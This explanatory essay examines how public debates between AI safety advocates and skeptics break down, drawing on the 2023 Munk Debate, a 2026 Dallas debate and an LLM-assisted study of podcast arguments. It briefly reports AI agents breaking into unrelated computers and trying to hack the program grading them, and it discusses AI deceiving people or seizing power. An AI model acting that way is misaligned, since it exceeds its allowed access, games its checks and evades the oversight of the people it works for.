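# How public debates between AI safety advocates and skeptics break down

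## What do AI safety advocates and skeptics disagree about in public?

AI safety advocates and skeptics disagree in public about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, how likely that is, and what governments and companies should do about it. Specialists had argued over these questions for years before 2023, when some of the field's best-known scientists began to warn the public directly. By autumn 2026 the dispute had reached the White House and opinion polls. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought so, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

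An advocate argues publicly that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and that governments or companies must act on it. One example is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning (the method behind today's AI) and turned to campaigning in 2023. A skeptic argues publicly that this risk is very small or far off, or that advocates have made a bad case for it. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a skeptic. An informed skeptic knows the technical field or the main arguments, so just hearing them will not change their mind. The clearest example is Yann LeCun, who shared Bengio's prize, now runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

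Advocates worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Humanity could lose control even if people lived on in comfort, if machines made every important decision and people could not take that power back. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could lead to either outcome. An example of misalignment is a company's software agents breaking into computers that nobody asked them to touch. Misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, could also lead to either outcome, for example if a chatbot helped a terrorist make a virus. Proliferation is the spread of powerful AI to more actors through published model weights, theft, copying or independent development. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models. These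 parameters are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

### The camps in autumn 2026

News outlets often divide the debate into two camps. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) set Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, against Huang, who dismissed the warning that AI could wipe out humanity as nonsense. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio, rejected this two-sided picture and described a range of competing voices. Four positions account for most of the debate, and some people hold more than one.

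People in the slow-down camp want companies to develop frontier AI (the most capable models) more slowly or to stop for a time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI progress has sped up sharply since the summer because AI now helps to build its successors, and that safety work can't keep up. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He says this doesn't mean halting progress, and he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, was more cautious. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated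 AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. At the other end of the camp, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argued for halting the race altogether through worldwide coordination.

A second group wants regulation, with or without a slower pace. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a proposed AI safety bill by comparing it with nuclear safety rules, which nobody would delay until the first meltdown. Amodei also belongs to this group. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Semafor, summarising another of his essays, listed among his proposals controls on chip exports to China and transparency rules, which a company could follow without slowing its AI development.

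Skeptics who think the danger is exaggerated include Huang, LeCun, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect progress toward general AI to take decades. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and listed "existential risk" among the names for what he called a campaign against technology. President Trump also resists a slowdown, but Ortutay and Sanders report that he does so because China would gain an advantage, a reason that would hold even if the danger were real.

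The last camp holds that the harms of AI systems already in use matter more than the risks of future ones. Its best-known advocate is Timnit Gebru, a former Google research scientist. The camp's concerns include biased systems, unlicensed training data, and lost jobs, and many people outside research share them. For example, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first worry was losing his work to self-driving trucks.

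Any single division into two sides groups together people who disagree on other questions. Gebru is on the same side as Huang if the question is whether to worry about extinction, but on the same side as Amodei if it is whether governments should restrain AI companies.

### The core argument and the replies to it

Advocates differ over details, but most of them rely on something like these five premises:

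1. Within years or a few decades, AI systems will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including the work of building better AI.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such systems pursue the aims their makers intend.
3. A misaligned system of that ability could do damage that nobody can undo, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control.
4. Competition will push companies and countries to build such systems before anyone has solved the alignment problem.
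5. Even a modest probability of that outcome justifies acting now, because conclusive evidence may come too late to use.

If all five premises hold, governments and companies should act before the danger is clear. Each premise has critics, some of whom may accept the other four.

Skeptics first disputed the premise about capability. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on why the sides talk past each other, compares two forecasts from 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen's best guess was that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 an AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the whole energy output of the sun. Some of the skeptics' doubts about what AI could do have held up poorly. According to Amodei, models that could hardly produce one sensible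 line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Doubts about what follows from such ability have held up better. Firms may take a long time to reorganise around AI, and it is still unclear whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that systems which propose and test changes to themselves do not, on their own, demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

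LeCun responds to the premise that nobody can reliably align such systems by arguing that people will build safety in step by step, as they did with jet engines. Advocates can now point to what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei grants that it's easy to shrug this off, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he says similar, milder cases have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The incident shows that present methods sometimes fail, but it can't show whether they will keep failing as the engineering matures, which is what LeCun disputes.

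Skeptics also doubt that irreversible damage could arrive without warning. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the California AI safety bill SB 1047, said he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for empirical evidence would mean acting too late. His position assumes that clear signs of danger will appear well before a catastrophe becomes possible. Advocates reply that a misaligned system might behave well until it had the chance to seize power. Amodei's own near-term scenario is less severe than the catastrophe in dispute. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That loss would be enormous but nowhere near extinction, and whether AI could cause something that severe depends on how much more capable the systems become.

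Almost everyone in the debate agrees that an AI race is under way, but they disagree about how to respond. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, so a joint mechanism is needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted human-level AI by 2027, agrees with safety advocates about this pressure and about how powerful AI will be, but rejects their remedy. He argues that if a three-month lead decides everything, any agreement to go slowly will collapse, so the United States and its allies should win the race and negotiate afterwards.

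There are two objections to the final premise, that a modest probability is enough. Ball argues that SB 1047 would have set a precedent for regulating new technologies on "almost entirely speculative risks" when many promising technologies are on the way. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, concedes that delay also harms people. People in Gebru's camp argue that attention and political will are limited and should go to harms that have already happened.

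### What researchers expect, and what a percentage claims

The best evidence on expert opinion is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the main results of the 2024 survey, whose report came out in 2026. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics who didn't work for a company. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ..." About 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

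The question's wording matters a good deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints one version from the 2023 round, which began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" and ended with the outcome in Alexander's quotation. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

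Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Alexander doesn't say which wording his "over half" is based on, so his figure alone doesn't show that researchers grew more worried between 2023 and 2024. He suspects that numbers collected now would be higher. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though this measures their views on policy rather than their probability estimates.

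Survey results also depend on who responds. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 round for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* chose to attend a discussion of the subject, and its average estimate beforehand was 50.5%.

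Neither side has the full support of these researchers. VentureBeat reported that in the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, and close to 58% called extremely bad outcomes a nontrivial possibility. The two shares add up to about 126%, so at least a quarter of the respondents must have held both views.

Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction expects that it won't, but may still find the risk intolerable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A skeptic who replies that AI will not kill everyone hasn't contradicted him. To disagree with him, the skeptic would have to say that the chance is much lower than 10%, or that 10% is tolerable.

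Personal estimates are even harder to compare because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. The figures below for Hubinger, Irving and Williams come from *Will AI kill us all*, Christiano's from Alexander, and Bengio's and Amodei's from *An International Agreement*.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time frame or condition |
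|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | extinction | within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction | none |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 50% | "doom" | shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none |
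| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | none |

Williams and Hubinger could agree completely, because one figure assumes that nobody intervenes and the other doesn't. The gap between the figures may only reflect how much Hubinger expects regulation to help. Some warnings include no figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over such fears, Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

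### What counts as a breakdown

A debate breaks down when neither side nor the audience can say afterwards which question divides them. People can argue well and still disagree at the end. If an advocate and a skeptic finish knowing that they differ on one point, such as whether a dangerous system would give warning signs before it did serious harm, they and the audience know what to look into next.

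As the headlines reported it, Amodei says AI could wipe out humanity and Huang calls this nonsense. Huang might mean that the probability is close to zero, that no plausible mechanism exists, or that the warning does more harm than good. Amodei would need to answer each of these differently, and readers can't tell which one Huang means. The 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, on whether AI poses an existential threat, provides a fuller record to examine.

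Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another, has names for several of the things that go wrong. The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim or lose the point. A prosecutor who can't prove guilt, for example, loses the case. A presumption is the position that stands until someone meets that burden, such as the defendant's innocence. Ball treats the freedom to build as the presumption when he asks for empirical evidence before any law, while Alexander, in his argument about nuclear plants, does not.

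An unstated premise is an assumption that an argument needs but the speaker doesn't say aloud, and an argument with one is called an enthymeme. "This model can help people make a virus, so its owner must not publish it" assumes that the same people couldn't get equal help elsewhere. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. Whether danger gives early warning is a crux for Ball if proof that it doesn't would persuade him to support a law like SB 1047. An adversarial collaboration is a study that people who disagree design or carry out together to find out why they disagree. For instance, an advocate and a skeptic might write forecasting questions for the next two years and agree beforehand which answers should shift each of their views.

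## What went wrong on stage at the Munk Debate?

Four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June 2023, and much of the time they were answering different questions. They spoke to a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a public call that spring to pause AI development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

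### The four cases

Rudyard Griffiths, the moderator, interviewed each speaker shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the transcripts. In his interview, Bengio mainly argued that once many people can use AI systems smarter than humans, somebody malicious or mistaken will almost certainly give those systems instructions that lead to a catastrophe. He added that AI could cause harm even without a malicious user. An AI system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays in operation and controls its surroundings, so a system with a slightly wrong goal might learn to deceive or control people.

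Tegmark described three routes to disaster to Griffiths. A rogue AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours and destroy us as a by-product, as people have wiped out species by clearing forests. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might control an obedient AI. Or, without any attack, companies, armies and governments run by humans could lose to those run by AI, leaving people with no control and no economic use. On stage, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, he also argued that technology's "blast radius" keeps growing, and that gradual refinement, which works for weaker technologies, won't work for superhuman intelligence.

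LeCun saw safety as "just another engineering problem". He told Griffiths that worrying about it in 2023 was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had yet invented the design that would reach human-level AI. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and test them in isolation before making them smarter. He didn't expect such machines to want power. He thought humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, and that orangutans, which didn't evolve that way, have no such desire. If the engineering failed, he expected people to drop the technology, as they dropped nuclear-powered cars.

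Mitchell argued that AI systems are tools without desires, and that society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it from sudden shocks. On stage she argued that the rogue AI story contradicts itself, because a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand that a request to fix climate change was not a request to kill everyone. She also pointed out that terrorists can already find out how to make weapons online, though she had told Griffiths that the other side's only plausible scenario was the one involving a bad actor.

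LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for reasons that don't fit together well. LeCun expected human-level AI and thought he could control it, while Mitchell doubted that anything like it was near. LeCun was closer to Bengio than to Mitchell on whether such machines are coming.

### What the votes can show

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting page failed to load at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many did.

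Accounts of the final support for the motion differ. One viewer reported 61%, taken from the end of the recording. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gave the skeptics a gain of four points. The organisers' page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists a three-point swing and names the skeptics' team as the winner. That would put final support at 64%, which is the better figure because the organisers counted the votes. In all three accounts, the skeptics gained and most voters still backed the motion.

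The three-point swing in the audience vote was a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023), summarizing The Hub's report, wrote that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but many more may have moved in both directions. If 9% of each camp changed sides, the majority would lose about six of its 67 points and gain about three from the minority's 33, for a net loss of three points. A four-point swing would take 12% of each camp, and a six-point swing about 18%. Commenters noticed soon after the debate that a majority view tends to lose ground this way even if both teams are equally persuasive, so the skeptics may have "won" only because they started with fewer supporters.

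The email vote is another problem. Measured support for the motion would have dropped from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind if half of its opponents had replied but only 44% of its supporters had.

The Toronto audience, like the one at the Harvard event, had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so neither result is strong evidence of what the wider public thinks. Unlike the Toronto vote, the Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched the answers 89 people gave before and after, which makes it possible to count how many changed their answers and in which direction. Among all 89, the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%.

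### Five changes of subject

Soon after the debate, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who openly sides with the advocates, published a list of five ways the speakers had talked past each other. He complained that they kept answering questions other than the one under debate, which was whether AI research and development poses an existential threat.

| What the speakers brought in | Question they answered instead |
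|---|---|
| Efforts to solve the problem | Will the danger remain once people have worked on it? |
| Timelines | Is dangerous AI coming soon, and will it grow out of today's language models? |
| Mood | Should people feel hopeful or frightened about AI? |
| Policy | Should governments restrict AI, and should companies publish their models? |
| Priorities | Which of AI's harms deserve attention first? |

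Byrnes used fire departments to explain the confusion over whether something is still a threat if people's efforts prevent it. Fires rarely spread through whole cities because cities have fire departments and fire codes. You could say that citywide fire is no threat, or that it's a threat the fire department keeps in check, and you would expect the same number of fires either way. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit the risk so that somebody would solve it.

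Byrnes thought this caused only a little of the confusion, and the analogy doesn't fit LeCun very well, because he wasn't relying on a special department. He told Griffiths that people won't want dangerous machines, so nobody without bad intentions has a reason to build them. Tegmark thought that commercial pressure had "thrown all our wisdom out the window". They disagreed about whether the market makes AI safer or more dangerous. The debate could have been about that, which is a much better question than whether a risk exists before or after someone deals with it.

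All four speakers and the moderator kept returning to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion gave no date and covered all AI research. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. On this point Byrnes was hardest on his own side, because he thought Bengio came close to conceding that the worry only makes sense if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. Bengio had been clearer when he told Griffiths, "even if it was 20 years into the future, I would be worried".

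It made sense for Mitchell to argue about the foreseeable future. She told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, and a motion about all future AI would have required her to rule out something she considers unknowable. A commenter objected to the meteor comparison because several independent space agencies could check the calculation of the meteor's path, and no comparable groups can do that for AI.

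Neither side's timelines have held up well. Tegmark said that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even by the following year, and it didn't come by then. LeCun said it was hard enough to get the best AI system to run for an hour without crashing, but by Amodei's account, models now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. LeCun also bet that by 2028 better designs would replace autoregressive language models, which produce text one piece at a time, as ChatGPT does.

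Byrnes used "mood" to mean that speakers on both sides made real arguments in a way that also told the audience how to feel. Mitchell compared warnings about AI to calls for restricting vaccines based on unfounded speculation. The comparison makes the fair point that unsupported fears can do harm, but it also likens Bengio and Tegmark to anti-vaccine campaigners. Tegmark had similarly compared skeptics in his interview to the characters in the film *Don't Look Up* who ignore an approaching comet.

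People notice reliance on rules of thumb more easily in their opponents than in themselves. One advocate who wrote up the debate accused the skeptics of relying on the rule of thumb that people have always feared new technology, and credited his own side with logic. A skeptical commenter replied that Tegmark's history of ever more destructive weapons, from rocks to nuclear bombs, was a rule of thumb too. That seems right, because both arguments extend a past trend to a technology that may not follow it. Neither is very convincing without a further reason to think that it will.

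Policy came up constantly, and Byrnes's complaint is strongest here because a person's view of the risk doesn't determine their view of policy. Byrnes thinks AI is a very big existential risk but weakly opposed a proposed ban on training the largest models. Mitchell denied the existential risk but told Griffiths that she was optimistic about governments regulating AI. Bengio also wanted regulation. An audience member who wanted AI regulated might have voted for the motion for that reason, even though Mitchell, who opposed the motion, would have agreed with them about regulation.

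Mitchell did most of the arguing about priorities. She said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms such as disinformation. That could be true even if the existential threat is real, so it's no reason to vote against the motion.

Byrnes's list leaves out a disagreement over the meaning of "existential risk" in the motion. Griffiths had defined it as the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover. Mitchell took it to mean something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity". Bengio, on stage, included losing control of our destiny while people are still alive. Tegmark's scenario of AI bosses and AI generals clearly fits Bengio's definition, but may not fit Mitchell's until much later, if ever.

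The word "threat" was just as loose. Tegmark said in his rebuttal that the debate was about whether there was a threat, not whether extinction was certain. LeCun conceded that nobody could disprove the science-fiction scenarios, but called the risk negligible. The debaters had not agreed on how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a threat, so LeCun could grant that disaster was possible, and Tegmark that it was unlikely, without either changing his vote. Giving numbers didn't always help. A viewer's summary had Bengio putting the existential risk at 10% to 50%, and Bengio had to explain that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

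### The case that the skeptics argued better

Tim Scarfe and David Foster discussed the debate on MLST, a machine learning podcast, and found the panellists' arguments largely speculative. They strongly disagreed with Tegmark's claim about the blast radius because he gave no credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction. Some commenters on forums where advocates discussed the debate made similar criticisms. One thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, including that AI would probably help against other existential risks and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. The same person accused Tegmark of appealing to authority and regretted that the organisers had invited him, but was more persuaded by Bengio, since the skeptics had only said things this commenter already believed.

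Another commenter, a self-described skeptic about AI doom, thought the whole debate stayed at an introductory level. This commenter rated Bengio the best of the four because he admitted his uncertainty and focused on misuse. They thought Tegmark did poorly because he relied on unsupported speculation and pressed his opponents for probabilities.

These critics objected that Tegmark had not supported his claim, not that he had changed the subject. Byrnes's five points don't cover unsupported claims, so someone who checks the debate only against them won't notice if a speaker sticks to the motion but never explains how a superhuman AI would get from a laboratory to killing everyone. Whether Tegmark owed the audience such an explanation depends on who bears the burden of proof.

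Most of Byrnes's list holds up despite the charge of bias. He accused all four speakers of drifting into timelines and policy, and he criticized Bengio most sharply on timelines. However, his point about priorities applies almost entirely to Mitchell, and his account of LeCun's view on safety efforts is a little unfair, as he partly admitted when commenters questioned it. He replied that LeCun sees extinction by AI roughly as most people see the possibility of everyone jumping off a cliff at once, which would be fatal but doesn't take a movement or a law to prevent.

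Byrnes and one of the skeptical commenters also saw the same weakness in LeCun's case. LeCun proposed "objective-driven" AI, in which a system pursues objectives that people set, within built-in safety limits. Byrnes thinks such a system would end up pursuing its own interests without regard for people, and he considers this the biggest reason he and LeCun disagree. The commenter thought LeCun might have misled the audience by not telling them the plan was speculative. LeCun had been more open in his interview with The Hub, where he said of the design, "we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." A debate about whether the design would work would have been much harder to follow, but the audience could have learned from it why two Turing Award winners disagree.

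Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense to understand what people want. Byrnes's best reply to her was that understanding a rule is different from caring about it, and he gave the example of intelligent sociopaths, who know that other people consider murder wrong. The example doesn't show that an AI would be like a sociopath, but it does show that Mitchell's argument, as she gave it, was incomplete, because she also needed to explain why the machine would care what people want.

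### Dallas, three years later

By 2026 such debates had moved closer to party politics. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026) described a contest on 9 September between Joe Allen, who wrote a book attacking transhumanism, and the investor Joe Lonsdale at Forum, an event where the new American right argues over the policies that divide it. Allen told a hard-right crowd that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that were "out of control" and had already broken out and invaded other companies.

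Allen's comparison of AI agents to immigrants relied on mood far more than the debate in Toronto did, because it attached AI to a subject on which his audience already had strong feelings. The metaphor's factual claim is fair, since AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, as in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. But human immigrants have their own reasons for crossing a border. Advocates and skeptics disagree in large part about whether AI agents have anything like aims of their own, and accepting the metaphor means taking Allen's side on that question.

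Timelines mattered less because Allen could point to something that had already happened and didn't need a forecast. Mitchell's demand for evidence was a strong reply to Tegmark in 2023, but it would have needed rewording in Dallas. She could still have said that a break-in at a company is far from a threat to humanity.

Debates are now often explicitly about policy, which ought to remove one of Byrnes's complaints, but a badly written motion can bring it back. In April 2026 Allen took part in an online debate, *Can AI Companies Be Trusted to Self-Regulate?* (2026), on a resolution that combined two claims, that "AI companies cannot be trusted to manage themselves" and that government must "thus" step in. Someone who distrusts AI companies but distrusts governments even more would agree with the first claim and still have to vote against the resolution.

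## Do the two sides differ over facts, forecasts or values?

Judging by what guests said on one podcast, advocates and skeptics disagree mostly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and much less about values. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where scientists and technology executives give long interviews. The researchers study organisations, where people who want the same thing often clash because they picture the problem differently, and they saw the AI debate as a similar case. Their first version covered 463 transcripts, and a September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes with a reworked method.

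### Taking an argument apart

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises. They sort the premises into five types by the kind of claim each one makes.

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | what a term covers | Existential risk means the destruction of humanity. |
| Current fact | what is or was the case | Engineers made turbojets safe over decades. |
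| Forecast | what will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually. |
| Cause | what leads to what | Gradual progress gives people time to add safeguards. |
| Value | what is good or bad | The destruction of humanity would be bad. |

The researchers counted a premise as a fact if the speaker asserted it as one, whether or not it was true, because they weren't trying to judge who was right. They also recorded how the premises connect, which could be one leading to another, two working together, or a value attaching to an outcome.

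Language models did nearly all of this work. At most stages two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic's Claude family, worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI and split the summary into conclusions and their premises. If a conclusion didn't follow from what the guest had said, they added the missing premise, on the assumption that the guest was trying to be coherent.
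2. They sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each one as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the risk.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and asked whether the same person could hold both. If so, the pair didn't count as a disagreement.
4. In the remaining pairs, they looked for premises that collided and labelled each collision with one of the five types.
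5. They asked whether each collision would disappear if the speakers settled an earlier one. A collision that depends on no earlier one is a root.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The researchers look most closely at the opposing pair of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99%, followed by many more nines.

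LeCun's argument has 15 premises, all of which he stated. Some repeat what he told Griffiths before the Munk Debate about turbojets, the evolved desire to dominate, and gradual progress that starts with much less intelligent machines. Others rest on his objective-driven design, which he thinks, unlike today's language models, can include a rule to obey humans. He argues that people can use other AI systems against any that go rogue, and that countermeasures have historically followed every breakthrough. He also assumes that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting lead. The remaining premises concern bioweapons and AI that manipulates people. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

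Yampolskiy argues from eight premises that the problem of controlling superintelligence is unsolvable in the long run. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. If somebody hacks your account, you get a new password and a new credit card, but with a machine that can kill everyone "we don't get a second chance". Its makers would therefore have to write the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years or more. Formal verification, mathematically proving that a program behaves as intended, can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that rewrites itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere. The models added a premise he left unsaid, that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.

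The models found seven collisions between the two chains, three of them roots.

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive gradually, which leaves time for safeguards. | Systems will keep changing themselves and meeting malicious people, so control can't last. | Forecast | Yes |
| Good AI systems can stop rogue ones. | An existential failure leaves no second chance. | Cause | Yes |
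| Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. | An existential failure leaves no second chance. | Fact | Yes |
| Step-by-step safeguards will keep AI safe. | Lasting safety needs software without bugs for a century or more. | Cause | No, depends on gradual arrival |
| Engineers can build in obedience. | No verification method can guarantee it. | Fact | No, depends on gradual arrival |
| Better AI is more controllable AI. | A system that rewrites itself can slip out of any guarantee. | Cause | No, depends on gradual arrival |
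| AI safety will develop as turbojet safety did. | Permanent AI safety is like perpetual motion. | Cause | No, depends on gradual arrival |

It seems doubtful that four of the seven collisions would vanish if the two men agreed about how AI will develop, as this reading implies. Yampolskiy already grants that companies may do a good job with the next few models. His demand for a century without bugs applies to whatever systems exist at the end of that century, however slowly they arrive. Whether AI arrives gradually matters more to his argument that a model might become superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run, before anybody tests it.

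Whether people could recover from the first serious failure seems a better candidate for the main root of the disagreement. Two of the three roots already come down to this question, because LeCun's proposal to stop rogue AI with other AI systems and his appeal to the history of countermeasures both conflict with Yampolskiy's premise about recovery. If people can recover, software doesn't have to be perfect, just as airlines don't need a guarantee that no plane will ever crash. If they can't, the turbojet comparison fails, because engineers learned from engines that broke.

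The seven collisions also leave out the most direct exchange between the two men. Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun said of AI, "We build it. We have agency in what it becomes." Yampolskiy replied that this was true when programmers wrote the rules by hand, but that developers now supply data and computing power and then test what training produces. He thought it could take two or three years to discover the basic capabilities of a model that took six months to train. This responds to LeCun's claim that engineers can build in obedience, but the models had drawn Yampolskiy's chain of reasoning from a different part of the interview.

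The first version of the study did pick up this disagreement. It allowed only one root disagreement per pair, and for LeCun and Yampolskiy the models chose whether anyone can control advanced AI through design, which they labelled a fact. After the revision, the same two interviews produced a forecast, a cause and a different fact.

### Extinction compared with companionship

The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and removed the 40 pairs that came from a single person, which left 9,182. The models classified 7,526 of these, or 82%, as conflicting. The researchers designed this step to miss as few disagreements as possible, so the share may be a little high, and no colliding premises were found in 49 of the conflicting pairs. The same test found a conflict in only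 37% of the opposed pairs about jobs and 26% of those about AI and human relationships, including AI companions. Guests who disagree about extinction are therefore more likely to be answering the same question than guests who disagree about jobs or relationships.

The table gives the share of each type among the roots, and its base rate, for existential risk and for AI and relationships.

| Type | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: base rate | Relationships: roots | Relationships: base rate |
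|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 24.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 6.9% | 34.2% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | 29.6% | 25.7% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 4.1% |

The base rate is the share of disagreements that would fall on each type of premise if they were distributed at random. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of premises of one type in both chains by the total number of premises in both, then averaged the results over all pairs. LeCun and Yampolskiy used 23 premises between them, of which 12 were facts, seven causes, three forecasts and one a definition. Facts therefore had a base rate of 52% in that pair and forecasts 13%, but each accounted for one of the three roots.

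The two sides dispute facts much less often than the share of factual claims in their debates would suggest, because speakers mostly cite facts that their opponents accept. LeCun would accept that perpetual motion is impossible, and Yampolskiy that turbojets got safer, but they disagree about what these facts imply for AI.

Values account for only 11.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk but 16% of all the disagreements, so a disagreement over values often follows from an earlier one. Two people who agreed on the chance of extinction might also agree on how alarming the situation is.

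About 76% of conclusions rest on at least one premise that the speaker didn't state. In the first version of the study, guests left out more than 90% of their values and about half of their causal claims and definitions, but they nearly always stated their facts and usually their forecasts. The missing causal claims matter because causes are the most common kind of root. A listener often hears what someone expects to happen without hearing why, and so can't tell where the other side would object.

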